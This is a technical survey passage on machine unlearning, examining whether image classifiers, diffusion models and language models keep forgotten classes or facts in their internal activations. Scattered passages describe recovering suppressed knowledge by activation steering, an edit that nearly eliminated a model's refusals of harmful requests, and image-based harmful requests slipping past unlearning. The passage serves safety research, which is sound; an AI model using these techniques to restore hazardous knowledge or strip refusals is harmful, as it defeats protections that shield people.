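After random-label training on CIFAR-10, the network never predicts the forgotten class, but a probe on its final activations still identifies 92.49 per cent of that class's images, almost as many as in the original network. Gao and colleagues also tracked accuracy during one such run, in which the forgotten class was airplanes. Output accuracy on airplanes fell to zero within the first few iterations, while the probe and nearest-centre accuracies stayed high throughout.

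### Why editing the head is enough

Gao and colleagues explain this result through neural collapse, in which classes form tight, evenly spaced clusters after long training. In a collapsed network, each class's row of head weights points from the average of all the cluster centres towards that class's own centre, so choosing the highest score amounts to choosing the nearest centre.

To measure the alignment, they scaled each class's row and centre to length 1 and took the distance between the two, which is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. After unlearning, this distance was about the same as before for the retained classes but had grown for the forgotten one. They call this feature-classifier misalignment, meaning that the forgotten class still has its cluster but its row in the head no longer points there.

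They also prove that gradient difference should produce this misalignment if only the head can move. Let $\mu_k$ be the centre of the forgotten class $k$, measured from the average of the centres, and let $w_k$ be the class's row in the head. If the network has fully collapsed, its centres stay fixed and the loss includes a penalty on large weights, then the optimal head has

$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad w_i\propto\alpha\,\mu_i+\beta\,\mu_k\quad(i\neq k),$$

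where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's row now points directly away from its centre, and every other row has tilted towards it. An image of class $k$ has its activations at $\mu_k$, so its score for class $k$ is $-(1-\gamma)\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$, which is negative. The weight penalty also makes the rows add up to zero at the optimum. The scores then add up to zero as well, so at least one retained class must score above zero, and the network never chooses class $k$. Edit 1 in the small three-class network did much the same by reversing A's row.

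The proof assumes that the features stay fixed, so it doesn't show whether they change in practice, but it does show that a network can pass output tests without any change in its features. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by running the same seven methods with everything except the head frozen. On CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten, all seven reduced output accuracy on that class to 0.01 per cent or less. For six of the seven, accuracy on the retained classes was also slightly higher than when the method could change the whole network, so someone judging by outputs alone would prefer the edits that left the features unchanged.

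Head-only edits worked less well in a few harder cases. With ten CIFAR-100 classes to forget, accuracy on the retained classes fell to 66.85 per cent when NegGrad+ edited only the head, compared with 70.80 per cent when it edited the full network. After a head-only edit with the SVD method, the network still recognised about half of the images it should have forgotten, but editing the full network worked no better.

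Gao and colleagues conclude that the networks forget by shifting only the last layer's weights, but this fits only some of the methods. It fits random-label training and SalUn on CIFAR-10, where probe accuracy fell by less than two points. NegGrad+ lowered probe accuracy from 94.02 to 67.09 per cent and SVD lowered it to 61.80, so both changed the features considerably.

### A network that never saw the class

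A probe identifies the forgotten class in the retrained reference network 77.35 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85.20 per cent on CIFAR-100, even though that network was trained without any images of the class. The CIFAR-100 figure is higher than those for the original network and all of the unlearning methods.

A class that the network has never seen can still be separable in its activations because the network learns features that many classes share. To tell horses from ships and trucks from frogs, it has to respond to legs, fur, wheels and metal, and these features also distinguish a cat from a car. The probe is trained on labelled images of the forgotten class, so it can learn the class for the first time from features that the network learned for other classes. Its accuracy therefore measures how easily the class can be learned from these activations using labels, not how much the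 network has retained about it.

The choice of classes supports this explanation. When Gao and colleagues removed a single CIFAR-100 class, such as bears, the retain set still contained similar animals, such as lions, tigers and wolves. When they removed ten classes, they took out two whole groups of related classes, for example the large carnivores and the large plant-eaters and omnivores. Without these related classes in its training data, the retrained network had a probe accuracy of 60.94 per cent on the forgotten classes, below that of every unlearning method.

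The retrained network's advantage over the original is harder to explain, since the original had seen the class. It may partly arise because the score counts only images of the forgotten class, so a probe that assigns that label too often gains accuracy. On the retained classes, the retrained network's own head scores 76.01 per cent and the probe 74.09, a loss of about 190 test images, while the forgotten class has only 100. In the original network, the head and the probe differ by less than a tenth of a point. Chance may also play a part, since the single-class CIFAR-100 results come from only five classes and vary widely between them, with a standard deviation of about 6 points for the retrained network and 16 for SalUn.

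Some of the paper's conclusions don't depend on the reference. Zero output accuracy doesn't show whether the features changed, because the head-only edits achieve it with the features frozen. The misalignment between the head and the centres is also measured directly, without the reference.

The evidence that unlearned networks keep information about the class is how far they score above the reference. After random-label training on CIFAR-10, the network scores 15 points above it with the probe and 33 with nearest centre, so it seems to retain some information. NegGrad+, SVD and SCRUB score 60 to 75 per cent on the same probe, but this is below the reference, so it is not evidence of retained information. When several classes are forgotten, every method scores above the reference on all three datasets, though NegGrad+ does so by little more than a point on CIFAR-100.

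Gao and colleagues, by contrast, treat lower probe accuracy as better even when it falls below the reference's level. They propose a head tied to the class centres that often achieves this.

Pretraining can make the reference useless as a control. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiments with ViT-S/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The reference was the same pretrained network, fine-tuned only on the retain set. When one CIFAR-10 class was left out, a probe on the reference still identified that class 97.71 per cent of the time, compared with 98.17 per cent for the original model and 98.64 per cent after random-label training. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so the reference had probably trained on many examples of the omitted class before fine-tuning.

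### Which weights change

SalUn is based on the idea that unlearning should change the weights that matter most for the forgotten class. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether the choice of weights makes any difference. They used the same random-label loss to update the half of ResNet-18's weights that SalUn selects, a random half, or all of them. They ran each version on ten classes from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100, with three random seeds.

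On CIFAR-10, output accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero whether unlearning could update only the weights SalUn selected, only a random selection or all of them. To test the features, the researchers averaged the activations of five images of the class and checked whether other images of the class lay nearest to that average. This identified 93.2 per cent of the other images with SalUn's selection, 93.9 per cent with the random one and 93.6 per cent with all weights. A statistical test confirmed that the three results agree to within five percentage points. The retrained network scored 41.5 per cent and an untrained one 25.5 per cent.

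The gap between SalUn and the retrained network is about 52 points on the five-image test but only about 6 points by linear probe, where they score 98.0 and 91.8 per cent. This is probably because it is hard to learn a class from scratch from five labelled images, whereas a probe can use thousands. A test with few labels may therefore better separate what a network retained from what the tester taught it. But the five-image test failed to distinguish the two networks on CIFAR-100, where both scored 25.5 per cent, only slightly above the untrained network.

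On the CIFAR-100 probe, Habbati and colleagues found that SalUn scored about five points above the retrained network, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it scored seven points below. The newer result covers twice as many classes and repeats each run. However, its reference trained for 40 passes through the data and the original for 182, which may explain some of the gap.

Habbati and colleagues also used CKA to compare each layer with the original on 200 forget images. The first three of the network's four blocks stayed close to the original, scoring about 0.9 or more. In the last block, SalUn's scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.43 to 0.82. Because all the images came from one class, these scores show only that the activations were rearranged within it. The class as a whole remained a compact cluster, almost as distinct from other classes as before. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures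 how much closer images lie to their own class than to the nearest other one, the forgotten class scored 0.66 in the original, 0.62 after SalUn and −0.09 in the retrained network.

To explain why the choice of weights matters so little, Habbati and colleagues summed the squared gradients of the weights in each layer, computed on the forget set. Before any unlearning, blocks 3 and 4 and the head accounted for about 92 per cent of the total on CIFAR-10 and 81 per cent on CIFAR-100. They argue that any selection of weights therefore mainly changes the same late part of the network.

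These percentages are less striking given the size of the layers. The paper's figures on SalUn's selection imply that blocks 3 and 4 and the head contain about 94 per cent of all the weights, so a gradient spread evenly over the weights would give much the same result. On CIFAR-10, SalUn even selects a larger share of the weights in block 1 (67 per cent) than in block 4 (48 per cent), although it also selects nearly all of the small head. The concentration isn't specific to forgetting either, since gradients on the retain set are similarly distributed, with 95 and 79 per cent in the same late layers.

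Unlearning doesn't require changing the late layers' weights. In a further experiment, Habbati and colleagues froze block 4 and the head and trained only the earlier weights, about a quarter of the total, with the same loss. Output accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4 per cent, because changing the early layers changes what the late ones receive. A probe found the class 96.8 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, almost as often as after SalUn.

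The five-image test on CIFAR-100 did depend on where the edit was made. It identified 59.0 per cent of the forgotten class after the early edit, compared with 67.9 per cent in the original network and 25.5 per cent after SalUn. The class is as easy to detect with the probe after SalUn as after the early edit, even though SalUn looks as thorough as retraining on the five-image test. Habbati and colleagues conclude that a loss on the outputs leaves the class separable wherever the edit is made, and that deeper forgetting would need a different loss.

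After unlearning, the networks labeled most airplanes as automobiles, automobiles as birds, birds as cats, cats as deer, deer as dogs and dogs as frogs. Habbati and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the feature space. But each wrong label is the next one in CIFAR-10's alphabetical list of classes, and a car looks more like a truck than a bird. The pattern would make more sense if the training had given every image to be forgotten the next label in the list instead of a random one. The network would then have learned to rename the whole class, and nothing in the loss would have broken up its cluster. Truly random labels might disturb the cluster more.

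### Putting the original features back

Jang and colleagues studied how an unlearned network can use a class's features, rather than what a probe can read from its activations. They took ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K dataset, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet). They then used 12 methods to make it unlearn birds or gas pumps.

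One study used sparse autoencoders to find features specific to the class to be unlearned, at layers 8, 9 and 10. It ranked the features by how often they were active on images of that class and how rarely on others, and kept the top 20 for CIFAR-10 and the top 40 for ImageNette. The original network relied on these features, since deleting them lowered its accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 points and changed its accuracy on the other classes by at most about half a point.

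They then ran each image through both networks and changed the selected features in the unlearned one according to

$$\hat h_j=h_{\mathrm{unl},j}+\alpha\,(h_{\mathrm{orig},j}-h_{\mathrm{unl},j}),\qquad \alpha=10.$$

Here $h_{\mathrm{orig},j}$ and $h_{\mathrm{unl},j}$ are the values of feature $j$ in the original and unlearned networks. The remaining layers of the unlearned network computed its prediction from the altered activations. If the network recognized the unlearned class again, Jang and colleagues concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

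For eight of the 12 methods, the forgotten class could be recovered with more than 80 per cent accuracy at one or more layers, and the same eight passed that level on both datasets. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

| Method | Birds: before | Birds: layer 8 | Birds: layer 9 | Birds: layer 10 | Gas pumps: layer 8 | Gas pumps: layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from the pretrained checkpoint | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 43.4 | 99.0 |
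| Random-label | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.3 | 99.8 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 | 33.2 | 100.0 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 95.9 |
| SSD (weakens selected weights) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 26.4 | 48.3 | 13.6 | 38.6 |
| EU-K (resets layers) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Jang and colleagues interpret these results as suppression for most methods and effective deletion for EU-K. The formula doesn't support that interpretation, because the features it inserts come from the original network and the unlearned network need not contain them. It adds up to ten times the difference between the two networks. If a feature is 1 in the original network and 0 in the unlearned one, the test can raise it to 10, but if the unlearned network kept the feature at 1, the test leaves it at 1.

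The small three-class network shows the consequence if we treat its second feature as the one to restore. Edit 1 reverses A's row in the head but leaves that feature at 2, so the test sets it to $2+10\times(2-2)=2$. A's probability stays at 0.01, and the class counts as deleted even though its feature is intact at the layer tested. Edit 2 cuts the link, which sets the feature to 0. The test raises it to $0+10\times(2-0)=20$, A's score rises to 40 and the class returns in full. The class therefore counts as suppressed even though the edit removed its feature from that layer, and it would still count as suppressed if the A detector had disappeared too.

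A high recovery rate shows that the weights of the layers after the insertion can still turn the class's features into the right answer. This finding applies to random-label training, SCRUB and SalUn, among others. It does not establish whether the unlearned network still computes those features from an image. A probe on the network's unaltered activations would test that more directly.

The zero for EU-K is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't show that the early layers have lost the class. In its usual form, EU-K resets the last *k* layers to random values and retrains them on the retain set while the earlier layers stay frozen. At any layer below the reset, the two networks have identical activations, so the test changes nothing and can't bring the class back. Above the reset, the retrained layers have never learned to connect the class's features with its label.

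The retrained network also casts doubt on the test, because it shows that the test can produce a class label in a network that never learned to use it. Jang and colleagues attribute the network's recovery to bird features from pretraining that fine-tuning on the other nine classes didn't remove. The survival of those features is plausible, and the high probe accuracy of Gao and colleagues' pretrained reference supports it without inserting anything. But the retrained network was shown no images labelled "bird" during fine-tuning, so its new head never learned which label goes with those features. It still output "bird" at least 95.7 per cent of the time. Training may have pushed the unused label away from the features of the other nine classes, so that a strong activation unlike any of them produced that label by default.

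Setting α to 1 would restore each feature to its original strength. A network trained from random weights without the class would be a cleaner control than one that started from pretrained weights. Jang and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that their features depend on the autoencoder's settings.

### Text-to-image diffusion models

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it over many steps until an image remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which enter the image network through cross-attention layers. *TRACE* (2025) explains that two tables of weights in these layers, the keys and the values, determine how the words influence the image.

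Concept-erasure methods intervene at different points. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. UCE and ESD-x change only cross-attention weights, while ESD-u and the task-vector method fine-tune the image network more broadly. *Concept Corrector* (2025) changes no weights and instead acts on the partly generated images.

Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, where the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, from removal, where the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept at all. They tested 13 concepts, including churches, golf balls and Van Gogh's style. When prompted with the concept's name, models edited with UCE produced a recognisable example 4.4 per cent of the time, and those edited with gradient ascent 0.6 per cent. When the original model made the first 5 of 50 steps and the erased model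 finished the image, the rates rose to 42.7 per cent for UCE and 1.1 per cent for gradient ascent, compared with 78.0 per cent for the unedited model.

This test has the same weakness as Jang and colleagues' restoration, because the original model supplies part of the answer. The low score for gradient ascent shows that the half-finished image isn't enough by itself. But gradient ascent also damaged the model more generally, leaving it with 52.2 per cent accuracy on unrelated concepts, compared with 75.0 per cent for UCE. Lu and colleagues also found that specially chosen inputs can bring back concepts that ordinary prompts do not. They judge all of this from the generated images, so their account of what happens inside the model is inferred.

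Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on seemingly unrelated images can bring back unlearned concepts, an effect they call concept resurgence. If the new images contain nothing of the concept, the ability to draw it must have come from information still in the weights after unlearning.

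## What happens inside language models when knowledge is unlearned?

Reversing one row of an image classifier's head is enough to hide a class. A language model's head has one row per token rather than one per fact, and the tokens that spell a forgotten birthplace also appear in thousands of other sentences, so suppressing those rows would damage much else. Retraining a large model for comparison is too expensive for most researchers, so Xu and colleagues compared each model with itself before unlearning, after unlearning, and after a short round of relearning.

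In most of their experiments, they trained Yi-6B, an open model with about 6 billion weights, to unlearn computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. In others, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to unlearn maths problems. They made a single unlearning request in some runs and up to 100 in a row in others. On Yi-6B they compared gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and random-label training, which here replaces the correct next tokens with random ones. They also ran gradient ascent and NPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model's probabilities on the retain set.

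### Four kinds of forgetting

Xu and colleagues sort the results by how much the model loses and how much relearning restores. Let $E(\theta,T)$ be the score of a model with weights $\theta$ on a test $T$. The weights are $\theta_0$ in the original model, $\theta_u$ after unlearning and $\theta_r$ after relearning. The two losses are

$$\Delta_u(T)=E(\theta_0,T)-E(\theta_u,T),\qquad \Delta_r(T)=E(\theta_0,T)-E(\theta_r,T).$$

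Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the forget set and the retain set, and non-catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is close to zero on the retain set. It is reversible if $\Delta_r$ is close to zero on the forget set, and irreversible if $\Delta_r$ stays large there. The definitions include no thresholds because suitable ones would depend on the method and task. The table gives an example of each combination from Yi-6B, with accuracy in per cent. Relearning used the forget set in every case except the last, where it used unrelated text.

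| Kind of forgetting | Example | Forget set, unlearned | Retain set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 78.9 | 65.5 | |
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | 1 request, gradient ascent with penalty, learning rate 3×10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 58.5 | about 77 |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, 5×10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 6.2 | 80.0 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
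| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | 50 requests, gradient difference on selected weights, 4×10⁻⁵ | 27.8 | 51.4 | 31.5 |

After a single unlearning request with gradient ascent, the activations hardly changed. CKA and PCA similarity with the original model were both close to 1 at every layer, except that PCA similarity dipped slightly in the first and last layers, and relearning removed those dips. The paper describes the drop in performance on the retain set as only 2 to 5 per cent, but with plain gradient ascent it was 11.5 points even at the lowest learning rate, so "non-catastrophic" describes that method only loosely.

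Xu and colleagues also measured Fisher information, which concerns the weights rather than the activations. For each weight $w_i$, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the right answer:

$$F_{ii}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^{2}\right].$$

A high value means that a small change in that weight would change the prediction a lot. After one request, the values shifted slightly, and relearning brought them back.

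A hundred unlearning requests at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ left Yi-6B almost useless, but its CKA stayed high. Its mean PCA distance from the original was 11.5 after unlearning and 1.4 after relearning. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, CKA stayed low even after relearning, the distance fell only from 133 to 105, and the Fisher values stayed low across the network. The damage to this model extended beyond the forget set. After relearning, it solved none of the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark, while the original solved 39.6 per cent.

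The point at which unlearning becomes irreversible also depends on the model and the task. Qwen2.5-7B solved 80.1 per cent of GSM8K problems before unlearning and none after six gradient-ascent requests at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, but relearning brought it back to 83.2 per cent. After 100 requests at 5×10⁻⁶, relearning restored none of its accuracy, although Yi-6B recovered fully from the same setting.

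Fine-tuning on the forget set also teaches its contents, so it is harder to tell how much of the recovery is old knowledge returning. Recovery after fine-tuning on other text is better evidence that the knowledge remained. In one run, gradient ascent had reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set to zero. Fine-tuning on an equal amount of retain text raised it to 75.9 per cent, and unrelated text raised it to 65.7 per cent. But accuracy on abstracts and code presumably counts correctly predicted tokens, many of which require only general skill in English and programming, which any text might restore. The experiments did not include a model that had never trained on these documents, whose score would separate recovered knowledge from general skill.

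The choice of relearning data can determine which kind of forgetting a model appears to show. Relearning on a tenth as much unrelated text raised the same model's accuracy only to 0.02 per cent, which would make the forgetting look irreversible, whereas relearning on a tenth of the forget set raised it to 67.3 per cent. This weakens the one example of irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, the result that unlearning is supposed to achieve, because the relearning in that example used either retain text or unrelated text. The example used WAGLE, a method that updates only the weights estimated to be most influential. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

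At the highest learning rate, relearning itself could damage the model. After six unlearning requests with gradient difference at 3×10⁻⁵, Yi-6B still scored 77.0 per cent on the forget set. Relearning on the forget set lowered that score to 61.6 per cent and the model's GSM8K score from 37.8 to 7.3. Relearning may therefore have caused some of the failures to recover at this rate, and a gentler procedure might have restored more.

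### How a small change can ruin the scores

To explain why some collapses are reversible, Xu and colleagues treat unlearning as a small change $E_i$ to the weights $W_i$ of each layer. If we leave out the function $\sigma$ between layers, multiplying out the changed network gives

$$\tilde f(x)-f(x)\approx\sum_i W_L\cdots E_i\cdots W_1x+\sum_{i<j}W_L\cdots E_j\cdots E_i\cdots W_1x+\cdots$$

The first sum contains the effect of changing one layer at a time, and the later sums contain the effects of changing several layers together, which matter more as the changes get larger. Suppose a network has 32 layers that each preserve the length of their input, and unlearning changes each layer's output by 1 per cent. If all the changes reinforce one another, the final output moves by $1.01^{32}-1$, or about 37 per cent, and the first sum accounts for 32 of those 37 points. If each layer changes by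 10 per cent, the output can move by 20 times its original length, and the first sum accounts for only 3.2 of the 20.

A small weight change close to the output can still ruin the token scores. A token's score is the dot product of its row in the output head and the final activations. If those activations have a length of 100, adding a vector of length 0.05 in their direction to one row raises that token's score by 5, which multiplies its odds by about 150. If the final activations point in a similar direction for most inputs, the model will favour the same wrong token almost everywhere, even though the activations below the head are unchanged.

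This account shows how accuracy can collapse with little change in the features. The evidence that this happened in Yi-6B, where the methods could change every layer, comes from the high CKA, not from this account. The formulas also leave out relearning, so they describe how far unlearning moves the activations but not whether further training can move them back.

Xu and colleagues observed that relearned models sometimes outscored the original on the forget set, and suggested that unlearning had improved the model's features. Extra training on the forget set is a simpler explanation. After 100 requests of NPO with the penalty at 5×10⁻⁶, Yi-6B lost only 1.3 points, so unlearning had done very little, but after relearning it scored 4.9 points above the original.

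### Which layers change

If most of the change is near the output, a layer-by-layer comparison should show it. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in five languages in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They translated TOFU's questions about fictitious authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B the answers in one language. They then made the models unlearn two of the 200 authors. Their main method trains a model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the correct answer. A separate language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

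A Qwen model that had learned the answers in Turkish scored 99 per cent on the forget set in Turkish and 11 per cent in English. Unlearning in English still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, which suggests that the two languages share an encoding of the facts. Consistent with this, a model that had learned the facts in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when told to reply in English. It could apparently find the fact from the German question but not express it in German.

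Xiang and colleagues then recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and measured their cosine similarity between the models before and after unlearning. The similarity stayed high through the early and middle layers and fell in the later ones. The similarity between a question and its translation also stayed almost the same after unlearning until the later layers. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the shared encoding largely in place and interferes with turning it into words.

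However, even unrelated questions had high cosine similarity, because all the activations share a large component. With PCA, which subtracts the average, the activations for Chinese questions before and after unlearning formed separate groups as early as layer 10. The middle layers therefore did change, but the change was small compared with the shared component.

A further experiment tested whether the facts were still available. Xiang and colleagues made the original fine-tuned model unlearn some different authors and recorded how its activations changed at each layer, using only English questions. This gave a unit vector $g^{(l)}$ for each layer $l$. While the model that had unlearned the original two authors answered questions about them, they subtracted this vector from its activations in a few neighbouring layers:

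$$h^{(l)}\leftarrow h^{(l)}-\alpha\,\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert\,g^{(l)}.$$

With $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.8, this recovered about half of the lost score in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma. The vector came from other authors, so it could not have supplied the forgotten answers. Those answers must still have been in the network, and the edit had suppressed them in much the same way for every author.

This is stronger evidence than restoring features from the original image classifier, because nothing in the vector describes the forgotten people. However, the researchers chose $\alpha$ and the number of layers using the forget set itself, so the figures are upper estimates of what an attacker could recover. Training a model to give one kind of reply also makes a common direction likely, but the researchers found similar patterns with gradient ascent and NPO, which don't train the model to give a particular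 kind of reply.

### What RMU does to the middle layers

RMU has to change activations because its loss pulls the activations of every forget text towards one fixed point at a chosen middle layer. If the forget loss reached zero, all forget texts would have the same activations at that layer and be indistinguishable there. In practice some differences may remain, and a probe can detect even small ones if they stand out from the noise.

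A close relative of RMU shows that activations can move a long way without losing any information. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested a version that adds a vector to each text's original activations instead of sending every text to the same place. The target for a forget text $x$ is

$$h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+c\,v,$$

where $v$ is a fixed unit vector. In Zephyr-7B, a random $v$ lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions of the WMDP benchmark from 54.4 to 26.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 2 points. The cosine similarity with the original activations on WMDP was 0.11. If $v$ is at right angles to the original activations, this means that the added vector is about nine times as long as they are.

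But adding the same vector $cv$ to the activations of every forget text preserves the distances between them. If training reached the target exactly, CKA on the forget texts would be 1 at that layer, a linear probe trained on the new activations would work as well as before, and subtracting $cv$ would restore the originals. The information would still be there, but the model would fail because its later layers cannot use the activations they receive. Dang and colleagues concede that their methods may mask knowledge instead of erasing it.

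This works only if the vector stays fixed. When the researchers drew a new random vector at every step, WMDP accuracy was still 53.1 per cent and cosine similarity was 0.98. Random vectors average to zero, so the average target was the original activation. RMU has no $h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ in its forget target, so resampling would pull its activations towards zero instead.

### Side effects of the chosen direction

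A random direction is unlikely to mean anything to the model. Dang and colleagues prove that, in a layer with $d$ units, its cosine with any given concept direction is at most $\epsilon$ in size with probability at least

$$1-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\epsilon^2}{2}\right),$$

provided that $\epsilon$ is not too small. With 4,096 units, the chance of a cosine above 0.06 is at most about 0.13 per cent.

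They then chose meaningful directions. For refusal, they trained a linear probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones and used its weights as $v$. Unlearning with this vector lowered the WMDP accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 58.7 to 31.8 per cent. It also made the model refuse every harmless request in the test, compared with 3.8 per cent before unlearning and 4.8 per cent with a random vector. Using a direction for truthfulness raised Mistral-7B's score on a test of common misconceptions from 28.2 to 34.1 per cent, and using one for naming capitals raised Zephyr's accuracy on that task, without instructions, from 24.6 to 69.0 per cent.

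The opposite edit removes the component of each forget text's activations along $v$. When $v$ was the refusal direction, this edit was intended to remove hazardous knowledge, but it also lowered Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 98.1 to 1.9 per cent, while WMDP accuracy fell only to 38.4 per cent.

These effects appeared on instructions and film reviews unrelated to the forget set. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles, so the loss did not directly protect activations on other kinds of text. A random target could also do harm. With one, Mistral-7B answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2 per cent of positive reviews, though the original model had always chosen one of the two.

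### Unlearning from text, tested on images

Researchers can use models that accept both text and images to test whether an edit affects a kind of input it wasn't trained on. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) made three such models unlearn harmful behaviour using only text or only images, then tested each on the other kind of input. Their loss combines gradient ascent on harmful replies, ordinary training on a fixed refusal, and a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless inputs. They froze the original weights and trained only small added tables of weights.

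In LLaVA-1.5, unlearning from text lowered the success rate of harmful requests made through images from 86 to 1 per cent. Yet the original and edited models had similar activations on those images, with a CKA (a measure of similarity with a maximum of 1) of 0.95. In the other five combinations of model and direction (text to images or images to text), unlearning transferred better when CKA was lower on the kind of input not used in training. Balaji and colleagues conclude that LLaVA uses the same decision boundary near the output for text and images, so moving that boundary changes its answers without changing the activations much.

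CKA is a poor test of that explanation. The researchers computed it separately for harmful images, so it would not detect whether the activations for those images had all shifted together towards a region that leads to refusal. A score of 0.95 therefore means that the activations kept much the same arrangement relative to one another, but they could still have moved. Measuring their displacement would show whether they did.

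Behavioural tests suggest that much of the harmful ability survived. The 1 per cent figure came from tests with images of written requests. When Balaji and colleagues showed the edited LLaVA harmful text in a wider range of styles, it failed to refuse 69.2 per cent of the time. An automated safety classifier labelled only 16.3 per cent of the replies unsafe, partly because many were broken or repetitive and partly because it missed some harmful ones.

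### Method, layer and learning rate

Whether unlearning preserves activations depends on more than the method. Xu and colleagues also tested RMU and UnDIAL, which lowers the scores of the tokens a model should forget, then trains the model to imitate its own adjusted predictions. The table compares these with gradient ascent after repeated unlearning requests. PCA distance is the mean distance from the original model on the forget set.

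| Method | Learning rate | Accuracy, unlearned | PCA distance, unlearned | Accuracy, relearned | PCA distance, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3×10⁻⁶ | 16.8 | 9.6 | 80.8 | 2.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 5×10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 11.5 | 80.0 | 1.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 133 | 2.1 | 105 |
| RMU | 3×10⁻⁶ | 48.9 | 1.6 | 79.8 | 0.3 |
| RMU | 5×10⁻⁶ | 22.1 | 10.7 | 78.5 | 0.9 |
| RMU | 3×10⁻⁵ | 2.3 | 40.3 | 45.5 | 33.4 |
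| UnDIAL | 3×10⁻⁶ | 46.5 | 1.4 | 79.5 | 0.3 |
| UnDIAL | 5×10⁻⁶ | 27.4 | 8.4 | 79.1 | 0.8 |
| UnDIAL | 3×10⁻⁵ | 7.9 | 24.7 | 61.3 | 8.8 |

At the two lower learning rates, models recovered almost completely from all three methods, including RMU, which is designed to move activations. At 3×10⁻⁵, models recovered most of their accuracy after UnDIAL, about half after RMU, and almost none after gradient ascent.

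The small distances for RMU understate how far it moves activations, because the measure registers movement along only two directions and RMU moves activations along a random one. In a layer with 4,096 units, only about 2 per cent of a random displacement typically falls within the plane of those two directions. Averaging over all layers lowers the measured distance further, since the layers below the edit don't change. Comparing forget and retain texts under the same method is safer. RMU moved activations on forget texts 1.6 to 2.8 times as far as those on retain texts, while gradient ascent moved them only 1.1 to 1.4 times as far, so most of gradient ascent's effect on the activations was not specific to the forget set.

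The layers that change most also differ between methods. Output losses mainly affected the later layers in both the multilingual and the image experiments. In the image experiments, CKA stayed near 1 until late in the network, and the largest weight changes were in layers 24 to 31. RMU instead changes activations from whichever layers the developer chooses to train. But Kaleem's probes failed after NPO, so using an output loss doesn't guarantee that a fact stays readable in the activations.

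## Must an unlearned model match a retrained one inside?

Researchers judge an unlearned model's activations by two standards. Under the absence standard, nobody should be able to find the concept in the activations. Under the retraining standard, the activations should look as they would if the model had never trained on the forget set. Gao and colleagues apply the absence standard to their probe scores.

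The retraining standard suits requests to delete data. Someone who asks a company to erase their photographs has a claim to a model trained without them, but not to one without any knowledge of faces. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, treats this standard as the definition of unlearning. It accepts that if the forget set contributed to a useful skill, an unlearned model has to lose that skill to the extent that a retrained model would lack it. A method that preserves the skill may still be valuable, but it doesn't count as unlearning under this definition.

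The absence standard suits hazardous knowledge. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making weapons doesn't care whether the model learned from the forget set or pieced the knowledge together from other documents. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that when the aim is to remove a capability, the forget set consists of examples of that capability, which need not come from the training data. Retraining without those examples might therefore change nothing.

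### Where the standards conflict

Gao and colleagues' probes showed that a retrained classifier can often separate a class it has never seen. On Tiny-ImageNet, the nearest-centre test identified the forgotten class more often in the retrained network (71.20 per cent) than in the original (60.00 per cent). A network whose activations exactly matched the retrained one's would therefore fail the absence standard.

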